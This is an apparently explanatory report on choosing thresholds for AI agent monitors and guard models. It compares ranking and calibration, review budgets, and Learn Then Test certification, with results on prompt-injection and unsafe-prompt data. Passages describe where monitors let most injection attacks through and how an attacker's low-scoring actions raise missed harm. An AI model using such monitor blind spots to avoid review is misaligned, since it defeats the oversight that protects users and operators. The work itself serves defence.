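A team that can't quantify harm, or doesn't know how quickly its reviewers tire, may still know how many actions they can review. Suppose the limit is 500 in every 10,000. Scorer A's two top groups contain exactly 500 actions, 77 of them harmful. Scorers B, C and E put the same two groups at the top, so the reviewers would get the same 500 actions. Only the cut-off differs: 0.05 for A, 0.50 for B, 0.01 for C and 0.40 for E. Scorer D is perfectly calibrated but gives every action the same score, so the team would have to pick 500 actions at random, and about 5 of them would be harmful.

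### Ranking and the review budget

The team doesn't need labels to find these cut-offs. It can sort last week's scores and set the threshold at the score that the top 5% of actions reach. The scores only have to rank the actions.

Provost and Fawcett, in *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments*, call this problem "workforce utilization". The staff can process K cases, and the system should present the best K. They argue that costs and base rates are rarely known precisely and often change, as in fraud detection, where the amount of fraud varies from month to month. They therefore compare classifiers by their points on the ROC graph. A point depends only on which cases a threshold flags, so A, B, C and E have the same points.

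A review budget can fall between the numbers of actions that two thresholds escalate. With scorer A, a threshold of 0.05 escalates 500 actions and a threshold of 0.01 escalates 2,000, so neither suits a team that can review 1,000. Provost and Fawcett solve this by choosing randomly between the two thresholds for each case. If the system used the lower threshold a third of the time, it would on average escalate 1,000 actions and catch 82 harmful ones.

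This approach can change which scorer is the better choice. In *Threshold Choice Methods*, Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri (2011) compared two models on one data set. Naive Bayes had a better AUROC than a decision tree (0.79 against 0.67) but a worse Brier score (0.33 against 0.24). They averaged the loss from wrong decisions over all possible cost ratios. When they used the cost ratio directly as a threshold on the score, the tree had the lower loss, 0.231 against 0.328. When they used it to set the share of cases to flag, naive Bayes's poor probabilities no longer mattered, and it had the lower loss, 0.188 against 0.248.

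These are averages over many thresholds, but a team with one budget needs good ranking at one cut-off. With 500 reviews, the rival scorer with the same AUROC as scorer A would catch only about 51 harmful actions. Provost and Fawcett conclude that, in most practical situations, choosing the best ranking means choosing the one that does best at the cut-off in use.

Some designers of agent monitors already choose their scores this way. In *STARS*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) score an agent's proposed calls to installed skills. They tune the score mainly on how well it ranks high-risk calls, including the share of them that land in the top 10%, and use calibration error only to break ties.

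### A cut-off chosen on labelled actions

A team with labelled actions can instead set the highest false-alarm rate it will accept and pick the threshold that catches the most harm within that limit. Statisticians call this the Neyman-Pearson criterion. With a limit of 5%, A, B, C and E all catch 77 harmful actions at a false-alarm rate of 4.3%. D can only escalate everything or nothing, so it has to escalate nothing to stay within the limit.

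Labels also make ranking sufficient when the aim is to minimize cost. With a review costing 1 and a harm costing 50, scorer B had a total cost of 10,000 at the cost-based threshold of 0.02. A team that tried B's own score levels as thresholds on labelled actions would find totals of 2,250 at 0.95, 1,650 at 0.50 and 2,400 at 0.20. The lowest of these, at 0.50, is no higher than A's total.

Provost and Fawcett read the same answer off the ROC curve. Lowering the threshold is worthwhile as long as the detection rate rises fast enough compared with the false-alarm rate. The break-even slope is

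(share harmless × cost of a false alarm) / (share harmful × extra cost of a miss)

A false alarm does 1 unit of harm here and a miss does 49 more than a catch, so the break-even slope is 0.99/0.49, or about 2. Lowering B's threshold from 0.95 to 0.50 raises the detection rate about five times as much as the false-alarm rate. Lowering it further to 0.20 raises both rates by 15 points, a slope of 1, so the team should stop at 0.50.

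These examples treat the labelled counts as exact. In practice the team has only a sample, and a threshold that just meets the false-alarm limit on that sample may exceed the limit on new cases. In simulations, *Neyman-Pearson (NP) classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics (NP-ROC)* (2016) found that choosing the threshold this way does not give a high probability of keeping the true false-alarm rate within the limit. The remedy is to sort the scores of harmless examples not used in training and place the threshold above one of the highest, leaving a margin that depends on the sample size.

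The most cautious choice is to escalate only actions that outscore all *n* harmless examples. With a limit of α, this goes wrong only if every one of the *n* examples missed the top α of harmless scores, which has a probability of (1 − α)ⁿ. To keep that probability at or below δ, the team needs

n ≥ log δ / log(1 − α)

harmless examples, the minimum that *A flexible model-free prediction-based framework for feature ranking* (2019) gives. For a 5% limit and 95% confidence it is 59. Using the second-highest score would take 93. Gao's 69 negative examples fell between the two, which is why that monitor's threshold had to sit at the highest score.

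The formula doesn't depend on the scorer. *Neyman-Pearson classification* (2018) points out that the guarantee holds for any amount of training data, which affects only how many positives the classifier misses. *HNPclassifier* (2026) extends the method to several ordered classes and limits how often a case is put in too low a class. Its guarantee also holds for any form of score.

Harmless actions are plentiful, so a limit on false alarms is easy to certify. Certifying a limit on missed harm requires harmful examples. To show with 90% confidence that a threshold misses at most 10% of harmful actions, a team needs at least 22 of them, and at a base rate of 1% it would have to label about 2,200 random actions to find that many. With only 22, the threshold would have to be the lowest score among them. For scorer A, there is an 84% chance that this score is 0.001, which would escalate every action,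 even though a threshold of 0.01 misses only 8% of harmful actions.

### Setting the threshold equal to a harm cap

A team that cares most about unreviewed actions may cap the harm rate among them. A cap matters only if it is below the base rate. Scorer A's traffic would meet a 1% cap with no review, so this example uses a cap of 0.5%.

The simplest rule is to use the cap as the threshold and escalate every action that scores 0.005 or more. *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models* (Messoudi and Mansar, 2026) examines this rule for fast models that return a score instead of text. No human is available in that setting, so the system blocks inputs that an agent monitor would escalate, but the mathematics is the same.

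To see what the rule relies on, count the harm among allowed actions. If n(s) actions have score s, then n(s)·m(s) of them are harmful. With a threshold of t, the harm rate among allowed actions is therefore

R(t) = Σ n(s)·m(s) / Σ n(s)

where both sums cover the scores below t. Now write m(s) as s + (m(s) − s). The sum splits into two averages:

R(t) = average of s + average of (m(s) − s)

The first term is the mean score of the allowed actions, and the second is their mean calibration error, which is positive when the scores are too low. For a calibrated scorer, the second term is zero and the first is below t, because every allowed action scores below t. Setting t equal to the cap therefore keeps the harm rate among allowed actions within the cap when the scorer is calibrated.

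Setting the threshold equal to the harm cap usually keeps the share of allowed actions that are harmful far below the cap. With scorer A and a threshold of 0.005, the system allows 8,000 actions, of which 0.1% are harmful, and escalates 2,000. A threshold of 0.57 would also meet the cap and would need only 100 reviews. It would allow 9,900 actions, of which 43, or 0.43%, are harmful. The rule is so cautious because it applies to each action a limit that the team meant for the average.

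The effect of wrong scores depends on the direction of the error. B and E give every action more than 0.005, so the system escalates all 10,000, which wastes reviews but can't break the cap. C's scores are too low, and the system allows 9,500 actions. The allowed actions have a mean score of 0.02% and a mean calibration error of 0.22%, so their harm rate is 0.24%. C therefore meets the cap with 500 reviews, a quarter of what A needs, because its errors happen to offset a rule that is stricter than the cap requires. C would break a cap of 0.2%, because the system would still allow the same 9,500 actions.

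So the rule doesn't need full calibration, only that the scores of allowed actions don't understate the risk, on average, by more than the gap between their mean score and the cap. As Messoudi and Mansar note, ECE doesn't measure this, because it averages the size of the errors over all actions. But a team that doesn't know its harm rates can't tell whether its case is like C's at 0.5%, where the rule happened to work, or like C's at 0.2%, where it failed.

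### Testing a harm cap with Learn Then Test

A team can choose the threshold by counting harms instead. The method that Messoudi and Mansar use comes from Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*. It starts from a finished scorer and a fresh set of labelled actions. Researchers call this the calibration set, although the method leaves the scores as they are. For a harm cap, it works as follows:

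1. Before looking at the labelled set, the team lists candidate thresholds, from the lowest, which allows the fewest actions, to the highest. It also chooses the cap, α, and an error level, δ.
2. For the first candidate, it counts the labelled actions that the threshold would allow, N, and the harmful ones among them, K.
3. It supposes that the true harm rate among allowed actions is exactly at the cap and calculates the probability of seeing K or fewer harms in N actions. This is the p-value. If the true rate were above the cap, so few harms would be even less likely.
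4. If the p-value is at most δ, the threshold passes and the team moves to the next candidate. At the first failure it stops.
5. It uses the highest threshold that passed. If none did, it escalates everything.

The p-value is a sum of binomial probabilities:

p = Σ C(N, k) · αᵏ · (1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵏ, for k from 0 to K

where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k actions out of N. Suppose a team has labels for all 10,000 of scorer A's actions, treats them as a sample of future traffic, and sets a cap of 0.5% and an error level of 10%.

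| Threshold | Allowed | Harmful | Harm rate | p-value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8,000 | 8 | 0.10% | below 0.001 | pass |
| 0.05 | 9,500 | 23 | 0.24% | below 0.001 | pass |
| 0.57 | 9,900 | 43 | 0.43% | 0.20 | fail, stop |

The team would use a threshold of 0.05 and review 500 actions, compared with 2,000 when it set the threshold equal to the cap. B, C and E would give the same counts and p-values at their own cut-offs. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) stresses that this kind of control holds whatever the quality of the model. With D, the only threshold that allows anything allows everything, at a harm rate of 1%. That threshold would almost certainly fail the test, so the team would have to review all 10,000 actions. A poor ranking doesn't invalidate the guarantee, but it can greatly increase the number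 of actions the team must review to meet the cap.

With probability at least 1 − δ, no threshold that passes has a true harm rate above the cap. Testing many candidates normally raises the chance that a bad one passes by luck. Stopping at the first failure prevents this, because a bad threshold can pass only if the first bad one on the list passes, and the chance of that is at most δ. The alternative, the Bonferroni correction, is to test every candidate at an error level of δ divided by the number of candidates. With 50 candidates and δ = 0.1, each would need a p-value of 0.002 or less.

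The testing order matters because a very low threshold may allow too few labelled actions for it to pass the test, whatever their labels are. If such a threshold came first, testing would stop there, so Messoudi and Mansar leave these thresholds out.

### How many labelled actions the test needs

Suppose the cap is 1%, the error level is 10%, and the team has labelled 500 of the actions that a threshold would allow. If one of them is harmful, the p-value is about 0.04 and the threshold passes. If two are harmful, the p-value is about 0.12 and the threshold fails. If three are harmful, the threshold also fails, with a p-value of about 0.26, even though the observed rate of 0.6% is well below the cap. A true rate of 1% would produce three or fewer harmful actions in about a quarter of such samples, so finding three is weak evidence that the true rate is below 1%.

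The test rejects some thresholds whose observed harm rate meets the cap, to avoid accepting ones whose true rate exceeds it. A team that accepted all of these thresholds would allow up to five harms in 500, and a threshold with a true harm rate of 1.2% would pass about 44% of the time. Under the test, it passes less than 2% of the time. In Messoudi and Mansar's experiments on real models, thresholds chosen with the test exceeded the cap far less often than those chosen with either simpler rule.

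If the team sees no harm at all, the p-value is (1 − α)ᴺ, and the smallest sample that can pass follows from the same formula as for false alarms. Here it counts allowed actions instead of harmless ones. At an error level of 10%:

| Cap on harm among allowed actions | Allowed actions to label, with no harm among them |
|---|---|
| 5% | 45 |
| 1% | 230 |
| 0.1% | 2,302 |

The number of labels needed is roughly 2.3 divided by the harm cap, so a cap ten times as strict requires ten times as many labels. The labels must also come from actions that the system would allow. Nobody normally reviews those actions, so a log of reviewed actions isn't a suitable source.

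These minimums are too small to rely on. At a threshold of 0.02, scorer A's harm rate among allowed actions is 0.24%, about a quarter of a 1% cap. But the threshold would still fail the test 43% of the time with a sample of 230, because the sample would contain at least one harm. With 500 labelled actions, it would pass about 66% of the time. With 1,000, it could pass with up to five harms and would do so about 96% of the time.

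The calculation also assumes that the labelled actions are independent draws. An agent's actions are grouped into tasks, and one misunderstood request can make a whole series of actions harmful, so 500 actions from ten tasks provide much less information than 500 from separate tasks. Messoudi and Mansar kept only one document per search query for this reason in their tests on ranking documents. A team working on an agent could label one random action per task.

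### What has to stay the same after deployment

Every threshold chosen from data depends on future traffic resembling that data. The rule used to choose it determines which properties must stay the same. Suppose the base rate rises from 1% to 5%, while scorer A's threshold stays at 0.02 and the distribution of scores within each class doesn't change.

| | Base rate 1% | Base rate 5% |
|---|---|---|
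| False-alarm rate | 4.3% | 4.3% |
| Missed-harm rate | 23% | 23% |
| Harm rate among allowed actions | 0.24% | 1.25% |
| Actions escalated per 10,000 | 500 | 791 |

The threshold still meets a limit on false alarms, because that limit depends only on how the harmless actions score. It now breaks a harm cap of 1% that it used to meet easily, although the scorer makes errors at the same rates as before. It also no longer fits a budget of 500 reviews.

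Calibrated scores wouldn't have prevented this. After the rise, 5% of the actions that scorer A puts at 0.01 are harmful, so A is no longer calibrated either. A cost-based threshold of 0.02 then allows 1,500 actions that are worth reviewing. The base-rate formula could correct the scores, but only if the team noticed the change and knew the new rate.

To keep reviews at 500, the team would have to raise the threshold on dangerous days. At a base rate of 5%, the 500 highest-scoring actions include about 322 of the 500 harmful ones, so the system misses 178, compared with 115 at the old threshold. On a quiet day with a base rate of 0.1%, reviewers would still get 500 actions, about 8 of them harmful. A review budget keeps the workload steady, but the number of missed harms rises and falls with the base rate. An agent can't wait until the end of the day to learn whether its action was among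 the top 500, so the system has to set the threshold from earlier scores and adjust it as it goes.

A threshold can stay within its limit on false alarms while missing more harmful actions. In the earlier example, an attacker adds 50 harmful actions that score 0.001. The false-alarm rate doesn't change, but the missed-harm rate at a threshold of 0.02 rises from 23% to 49%. Messoudi and Mansar state that their guarantee doesn't cover attackers who adapt, or any other shift between the labelled data and deployment.

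The score's scale must stay the same too. If a model update turned scorer A into scorer C, AUROC would not change, but the old threshold of 0.02 would miss 43 harmful actions instead of 23. A team that relies on ranking alone has to choose its threshold again whenever the model or its prompt changes.

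## How do language models' scores do on both counts, and what do fixed thresholds do with them?

Scorers A to E are invented, but real language models often produce scores like those of B, C and E. They rank cases well, but their values are far from the rates at which the outcome occurs. Much of the evidence comes from chat messages and other short texts, and some comes from recordings of what agents did. Neither reliably shows how well a model scores an agent's next action. Readers can usually tell whether a message is harmful by reading it, but often can't tell from a command alone whether it will do damage.

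### Good ranking, unreliable values

In 2024, Cruz and colleagues tested 17 language models on records about people, not messages or actions. They gave each model ten facts about a US resident from census data and asked whether the person earned more than $50,000 a year. About 37% of the 160,000 people did. The models chose between two lettered answers, and the researchers computed the risk score from the probability the model assigned to each letter.

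Fourteen of the 17 language models ranked people better than a logistic regression, a simple statistical model that the researchers had fitted to 1.5 million other records. Those fourteen had AUROCs from 0.80 to 0.86, compared with 0.79 for the regression. But the language models were less well calibrated, with ECEs from 0.14 to 0.63, compared with 0.03 for the regression.

With a fixed threshold, this miscalibration leads to wrong decisions. Llama 3 8B had an AUROC of 0.81, slightly higher than the logistic regression's, but at a threshold of 0.5 it classified only 38% of people correctly, against 74% for the logistic regression. Answering "no" for everyone would have been right 63% of the time.

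Whether a model was underconfident or overconfident depended on its training. Base models, which have only learned to continue text, gave scores bunched around 0.5. Instruction-tuned models, which developers train further to follow requests, often gave scores near 0 or 1. Both versions of Llama 3 70B had an AUROC of 0.86, but the base version was underconfident by 7 percentage points on average and the instruction-tuned version was overconfident by 22. At a threshold of 0.02, scores bunched around 0.5 would send nearly every case to a reviewer. Overconfident scores near 0 would leave cases with a true risk well above 2% unreviewed.

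Most instruction-tuned models were better calibrated when the researchers asked them to write the probability as a number. GPT-4o mini's ECE fell from 0.24 to 0.05, while its AUROC fell slightly, from 0.85 to 0.83. The improvement was much smaller for Llama 3 70B, whose ECE fell only from 0.27 to 0.25. At least one model was well calibrated on each of the study's five tasks, but which one depended on the task.

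Calibration also differed between groups of people. With lettered answers, the instruction-tuned Mixtral 8x22B gave Black people scores that were on average 0.17 lower than those of Asian people with the same true chance of a high income. A shared threshold would therefore hold the two groups to different standards, even if the model ranked people equally well within each.

### Calibration and error ranking on messages

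Liu and colleagues found similar problems in guard models. The lowest ECE among the nine models, averaged over the test sets, was 14.4% for users' prompts and 11.4% for other models' replies. Several models assigned at least 90% confidence to most of their labels. On prompts that attackers had disguised to get past safeguards, one model had an F1 score (which combines precision and the detection rate) of 92.8% and an ECE of 34.9%. Another model's ECE ranged from 5.8% to 39.4% depending on which language model had written the replies. The ECE figures are for confidence in the chosen label, and the study reports F1 rather than AUROC.

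That study covered only specialized guard models. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) tested six general-purpose models and four guards on the same set of about 1,400 short texts, drawn from seven existing benchmarks. The texts were mostly prompts, replies and comments, and roughly half were harmful. Each model decided whether to flag each text, and Hu took its confidence from the probabilities of the two possible answers.

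Hu measured ECE, which again concerns confidence in the label, and also how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. If people review the half of the texts a model is least confident about, the model should make fewer errors on the other half.

| Model | ECE | ECE after correction | Error rate, all texts | Error rate, most confident half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.126 | 0.038 | 13.6% | 4.4% |
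| OLMo-2-7B | 0.127 | 0.048 | 32.2% | 24.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.168 | 0.037 | 17.3% | 8.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.195 | 0.051 | 20.5% | 8.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.197 | 0.035 | 25.5% | 12.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.368 | 0.118 | 46.4% | 33.2% |

OLMo and Qwen2.5-32B have almost the same ECE, but review helps Qwen much more. Qwen's error rate falls by two-thirds on the more confident half, while OLMo's falls by less than a quarter. A team that chose the best-calibrated smaller model would get OLMo, which misses 54% of the harmful texts, more than any other smaller model.

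However, OLMo accounts for most of the disagreement between the two measures. Hu's overall measure of error ranking puts the other five models in the same order as ECE does. Among the guards, the two measures also disagree about ShieldGemma, though less sharply. Its ECE is lower than the average for general-purpose models (0.178 against 0.205), but it ranks its errors less well than they do. It also misses half of the harmful texts, partly because its policy covers only four kinds of harm.

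The "after correction" column shows the results of temperature scaling, which divides the logarithm of the odds of "flag" by a single constant, T. If T is above 1, every probability moves toward 0.5. Hu fitted T for each general-purpose model on half of the texts and tested it on the other half. T was between 2.7 and 9.0, so all six models had been overconfident, and the correction cut ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. The order of the scores stayed the same, so AUROC would not change.

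Temperature scaling doesn't change any labels either, because a probability above 0.5 stays above 0.5. But it drastically changes decisions at a low threshold. Gemma's T was 6.2, which turns a score of 0.02 into 0.35. If the threshold stayed at 0.02, the system would escalate every text with an original score above about 3 in 100 billion. A team that had chosen 0.02 by testing cut-offs on labelled cases would have to move its threshold to 0.35 to keep the same decisions.

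A team that had derived the 0.02 threshold from costs would need to correct the scores for the base rate as well as for overconfidence, because half of the texts in the test are harmful. If the corrected score of 0.35 were accurate on the test, the same score would correspond to a harm rate of about 0.5% in traffic where 1% of texts are harmful.

The scores also depended on details of the prompt that have nothing to do with harm. Hu tested four of the models on three benchmarks with the letters for "flag" and "do not flag" swapped. On a set of moral judgments, OLMo had missed 80% of the harmful texts and flagged 3% of the harmless ones. With the letters swapped, it missed 2% and flagged 73%. Rewording the instructions had a smaller effect, and the Llama and Qwen models erred in the same direction throughout. But for a model like OLMo, a threshold chosen with one version of the prompt could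 be useless with another.

Hu also asked the models to state their confidence from 1 to 10. For all six, these numbers were better calibrated than the probabilities computed from the answers, but worse at ranking errors. Cruz and colleagues found the same trade-off for most instruction-tuned models. Teams can't always choose between the two, since some providers don't release the answer probabilities. Hu could get only stated confidence from GPT-5.4-mini, for example. The six models in the table are small or mid-sized and well behind the current best, so their error rates are weak evidence about newer systems.

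### A high AUROC and a useless threshold

Messoudi and Mansar tested newer models in September and October 2026, measuring both AUROC and ECE against actual harm rates. Half the messages in one of their data sets are prompt injections, which try to make a language model follow an attacker's instructions. Qwen3Guard, a guard model with 0.6 billion parameters, ranked these messages very well, with an AUROC of 0.968, but its ECE was 0.474.

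The researchers wanted at most 15% of allowed inputs to be harmful, and they first set the threshold to that same 15%. With this threshold, 47.8% of allowed inputs were harmful, barely below the 50% with no check. The 1,050 test inputs included 525 attacks, and the percentages imply that the system let through about 480 of them.

They then chose a threshold for the same scores with Learn Then Test, which tests each candidate threshold on labelled cases. This certified threshold let through about 76 attacks instead of 480, reducing the share of harmful inputs among those allowed to 13.5%, and the system still accepted 93.1% of benign inputs. The ranking was already good enough, but most attacks had scores far below 0.15.

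On ordinary chat prompts, the same model with the same threshold of 0.15 kept the harmful share to 10.8%. A likely reason for the difference is that Qwen3Guard screens for unsafe content, and an instruction to ignore earlier instructions may contain nothing unsafe in that sense. Its score can still be slightly higher for attacks than for benign messages, which is enough for a good ranking.

The team might not have noticed the problem from the ECE either. Every benign message in the injection test scored below 0.05. If only 1% of messages were attacks, nearly all traffic would be benign messages scored close to the true rate, and the ECE would be below 0.05. The threshold of 0.15 would still miss about 91% of the attacks.

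Here are the results for messages from several of the models, with a cap of 15%. Jev, Span-01 and OpenAI's GPT-6-Luna return a score instead of text. Jev's developer advertises its scores as well-calibrated probabilities. WildGuardMix and Aegis are sets of user prompts.

| Model and data | AUROC | ECE | Threshold = cap: harmful among allowed | Benign accepted | Certified threshold: harmful among allowed | Benign accepted |
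|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard, injections | 0.968 | 0.474 | 47.8% | 100% | 13.5% | 93.1% |
| Qwen3Guard, WildGuardMix | 0.950 | 0.085 | 10.8% | 94.3% | 11.4% | 95.1% |
| Jev, WildGuardMix | 0.963 | 0.034 | 3.3% | 68.7% | 12.8% | 96.8% |
| Jev, Aegis | 0.936 | 0.183 | 20.8% | 83.8% | 11.7% | 67.0% |
| GPT-6-Luna, injections | 0.888 | 0.262 | 27.0% | 94.3% | none passed | |
| Span-01, Aegis | 0.565 | 0.500 | 60.9% | 95.3% | none passed | |

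Jev was well calibrated on WildGuardMix, so setting the threshold equal to the cap was safe but strict, as it was for scorer A. The certified threshold let through about 130 more benign prompts and about 55 more harmful ones. That is an improvement only for a team that would accept a harmful share of 15%. The stricter threshold is better if letting a harmful prompt through is much worse than blocking a benign one, which a cap alone doesn't specify.

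Jev's calibration didn't carry over to Aegis, where the same threshold of 0.15 broke the cap. The prompts in both data sets are labeled safe or unsafe, but 44% of the WildGuardMix prompts are harmful, compared with 67% of the Aegis prompts. Aegis's higher base rate probably explains part of the difference, and differences between the labels may explain some of the rest.

Span-01 ranked the Aegis prompts barely better than chance, and no threshold on its scores passed the test. On the injection data its AUROC was 0.288, so it tended to score attacks lower than benign messages.

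GPT-6-Luna's failure on injections shows that a fairly high AUROC isn't always enough. Even with a threshold of 0.05, nearly 23% of the messages it allowed were attacks. It gave too many attacks its lowest scores, and a system that limits harm among allowed inputs relies on that part of the ranking.

### Three rules for choosing the threshold

Messoudi and Mansar tested nine models on six data sets, in 47 combinations because not every model was tested on every set. They tried each combination with caps of 5%, 10%, 15%, 20%, 40% and 50%, which gave 282 settings. Two of the data sets consist of documents, where the more serious error is discarding a relevant one. Besides the two rules above, they tested one that picks the most permissive threshold that meets the cap on the labelled sample, with no margin for chance. The table covers the settings in which a rule produced a threshold and the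 system allowed at least one test case.

| Rule | Settings with a result | Cap exceeded on test data | Average excess | Largest excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold equal to the cap | 250 | 105 (42.0%) | 7.1 points | 73.3 points |
| Best threshold on the labelled sample | 209 | 108 (51.7%) | 1.2 points | 8.6 points |
| Learn Then Test | 153 | 12 (7.8%) | 0.1 points | 3.5 points |

(The average excess counts a setting that met the cap as zero.)

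The rule without a margin breaks the cap about half the time, as expected for a threshold that only just meets the cap on the labelled sample, but these failures are small. Setting the threshold equal to the cap fails less often, but some of its failures are very large because nothing ensures that the scores match the data. The evidence for the largest failure is limited, since it comes from only about 23 Aegis prompts, 18 of them harmful, which Span-01 allowed with a cap of 5%.

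The table's percentages don't compare the rules on equal terms, because Learn Then Test produced no threshold in 129 settings, and those tended to be the hard ones. A fairer comparison uses only the 24 settings with a 15% cap where it did produce a threshold. Learn Then Test exceeded the cap in 1 of these settings, and the rule without a margin exceeded it in 16. Setting the threshold equal to the cap failed in 7 of the 23 settings where that rule allowed anything. Learn Then Test's certified thresholds still did much better, but the gap between 42% and 7.8% exaggerates their advantage over trusting the scores.

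In 16 of the 18 settings where no threshold passed at a 15% cap, a threshold equal to the cap let too much harm through. But teams with strict caps often get no threshold. With a 5% cap, Learn Then Test certified one in only 10 of 47 settings, and in the rest the system had to block every input.

Some of Learn Then Test's failures to certify a threshold seem avoidable. A small open model called Kev had an AUROC of 0.944 on injections. With a cap of 5%, the rule without a margin found a threshold that allowed 72% of benign messages with a harmful share of 5.7%. That threshold would easily have met a cap of 15%, yet Learn Then Test certified nothing at 15%. The method stops at the first failure, so a few attacks among Kev's lowest scores almost certainly ended the test early.

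Fine-tuning Kev on about 10,000 labelled examples, drawn mostly from the same sources, made refusals rarer. At a cap of 15%, the number of data sets with a certified threshold rose from one to all six. On a set of programming questions, Kev's ECE worsened from 0.051 to 0.160, but its AUROC improved from 0.599 to 0.810, and a threshold passed where none had before.

These results come from data in which 44% to 67% of the cases are harmful or relevant. An agent with scorer A's base rate of 1% would meet a cap of 15% even if it escalated nothing, and a useful cap would need far more labels. If Qwen3Guard made errors at the same rates in traffic with 1% injections, the threshold of 0.15 would leave a harm rate of about 0.9% among allowed messages, compared with about 0.16% for the certified threshold. The roughly 1,000 labelled messages in the study would be too few to certify a rate that low.

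The test sets are also small, with 250 to 1,050 cases each, and the researchers split each data set only once. The 95% interval for Qwen3Guard's 13.5% runs from about 10% to 17%, so the true rate could be above the cap. The interval for the other threshold runs from 44% to 51%, so chance doesn't explain the difference between them. But the result comes from one very small guard model, and a larger one might score injections higher.

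### Recorded agent runs

One of the six data sets, ATBench, comes closer to agents' actions. It contains recordings of agents' runs, and each model judged after the fact whether a run was unsafe. Messoudi and Mansar shortened long recordings, chose thresholds on 250 runs and tested them on another 250, of which 47.6% were unsafe. These are the results with a cap of 15%.

| Model | AUROC | ECE | Unsafe among allowed, certified threshold | Safe runs accepted |
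|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kev, fine-tuned | 0.938 | 0.059 | 14.6% | 89.3% |
| Regression on text embeddings | 0.882 | 0.151 | 10.1% | 67.9% |
| GPT-6-Luna | 0.842 | 0.230 | 12.0% | 55.7% |
| Span-01 | 0.779 | 0.101 | none passed | |
| Jev | 0.768 | 0.076 | none passed | |
| Solar-Decide | 0.688 | 0.274 | none passed | |
| Kev, original | 0.457 | 0.255 | none passed | |

The three models with the highest AUROC got a certified threshold and the other four didn't. ECE would have been a poor guide to which models got one. Jev had a third of GPT-6-Luna's ECE, but its scores didn't separate safe from unsafe runs well enough for any threshold to be certified. With Jev's scores and the threshold equal to the cap, the system allowed only 3.1% of safe runs, and two of the six runs it allowed were unsafe.

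With only 250 test runs, the rates are rough. The interval for GPT-6-Luna's 12.0% is about 5% to 20%. The task is also easier in one way than scoring an action before it happens, because a recording can include what happened afterwards. The model makes one judgment about a whole run, so the results can't show whether it would have picked out the step that caused the damage.

### Proposed coding actions

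Turan's study uses 125 examples of actions that a coding agent would propose before running them, including installing a package, deploying to a test server, and disguised deletion commands. Turan chose many of them to be hard to judge. Fixed rules scored the clear cases, and a language model, Claude Haiku, gave the others a risk score from 0 to 100. Turan labelled 42 actions as safe, 52 as needing approval, and 31 as actions to block.

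The study weighted a missed escalation 50 times as heavily as an unnecessary one. Under that weighting, the best threshold for Haiku's scores was 0, which escalates every action. For Claude Sonnet, a stronger model, it was 10, which escalated all but a few actions.

This is weaker evidence about the scores than it seems, because two-thirds of the actions are dangerous. Running an action that needed approval counts as much as 5 needless escalations, and the average across both kinds of dangerous action is about 22. Allowing a group of actions therefore lowers the total penalty only if fewer than about one in 22 of them are dangerous, and a sizeable group that safe would be hard to find even with good scores.

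The ranking looks fairly good. Turan measures it by the share of allowed actions that are dangerous, averaged as the system allows more and more of the set, so lower is better. Haiku got 0.374 and Sonnet got 0.351. A random order would get about 0.66, and even a perfect order would get about 0.30, because the system eventually has to allow the dangerous actions too. But Haiku gave some dangerous actions scores among the lowest, so catching every dangerous action meant escalating nearly all the safe ones. GPT-6-Luna's ranking on injections was also good overall but poor in the range that mattered for the threshold.

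Turan did not measure calibration, and the result would have depended heavily on whose judgments were used as labels. To see how much reviewers might disagree, Turan had a language model label the actions in three roles, as a cautious, a pragmatic and a strict reviewer. Their agreement was moderate, at 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is complete agreement. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 of the 125 actions safe, and the cautious one 45.

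The share of dangerous actions is 30% by the pragmatic reviewer's labels and 64% by the cautious reviewer's, so no set of scores can be calibrated to both. An average score of 0.64 would match the cautious reviewer's rate but be 34 percentage points too high for the pragmatic one. Such a disagreement can affect ranking less, as long as the reviewers differ mainly in how much danger they tolerate and not in which actions they find more dangerous. The three reviewer roles stand in for people, though, and real reviewers may agree more or less than they did.

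### When the model decides whether to escalate

Some systems have no explicit threshold and let the model decide when to escalate. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight models on predicting recorded human decisions, such as whether a lender approved a loan or whether readers found a comment toxic. After each prediction, the model chose whether to act on it or hand the case to a person. The relevant probability is the chance that the model's prediction is right, and none of the cases was an action proposed by an agent.

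The researchers told each model how accurate predictions of that kind were and recorded how often it escalated. They then fitted a straight line to each model's results and read off its implicit threshold, the accuracy at which the model would escalate half the time. This threshold was 53% for GPT-5-mini, 56% for Qwen3.5-9B and 91% for GPT-5-nano. For Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B it was over 100%, which means the fitted escalation rate stayed above one-half even at perfect accuracy.

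Under the cost rule, these thresholds mean that GPT-5-mini behaved as if a mistake cost about twice as much as an escalation, and GPT-5-nano as if it cost about 11 times as much. The prompts in this part of the study gave no costs, so neither model was wrong by any stated standard. But a team that switched from one to the other would change its escalation policy without deciding to. Larger models weren't consistently more cautious than smaller ones, so the team couldn't have predicted the change from model size.

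The researchers also inferred each model's estimate of its own accuracy. They measured how often the model escalated when given no accuracy figure, then found the stated accuracy that had earlier produced the same rate. GPT-5-mini's self-estimate averaged 80%, close to its actual accuracy of 78%, but it was 38 points too low for one group of loan applications and 27 points too high for one group of comments. GPT-5-mini would therefore send too many of those loan decisions to people and too few of those comments.

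Overconfidence was more common than underconfidence, occurring in 201 of 304 combinations of model and type of case, but it didn't predict how often a model escalated. Mixtral 8x7B gave the highest estimate of its own accuracy among the eight models, 97%, yet it was among the least likely to act. A team would have to measure a model's estimate of its accuracy and its implicit threshold separately, since either can be off while the other is fine.

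Fine-tuning removed almost all of Qwen3.5-9B's errors in applying the cost rule, including on a task that it had not trained on. The researchers trained it on worked examples that showed how to take the accuracy from the prompt, calculate the expected cost of a mistake and compare it with the cost of escalating. When they removed the accuracy figure from the prompt, the model made one up, and the share of right choices fell from nearly 100% to about 84%.

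## How can a team check that a threshold does what it promises?

A team can check its threshold directly, whatever method it used to choose it. It only has to measure what happens at the cut-off, using labelled actions that played no part in the choice. These are the main rates for scorer A at a threshold of 0.02 if the team has labels for all 10,000 actions.

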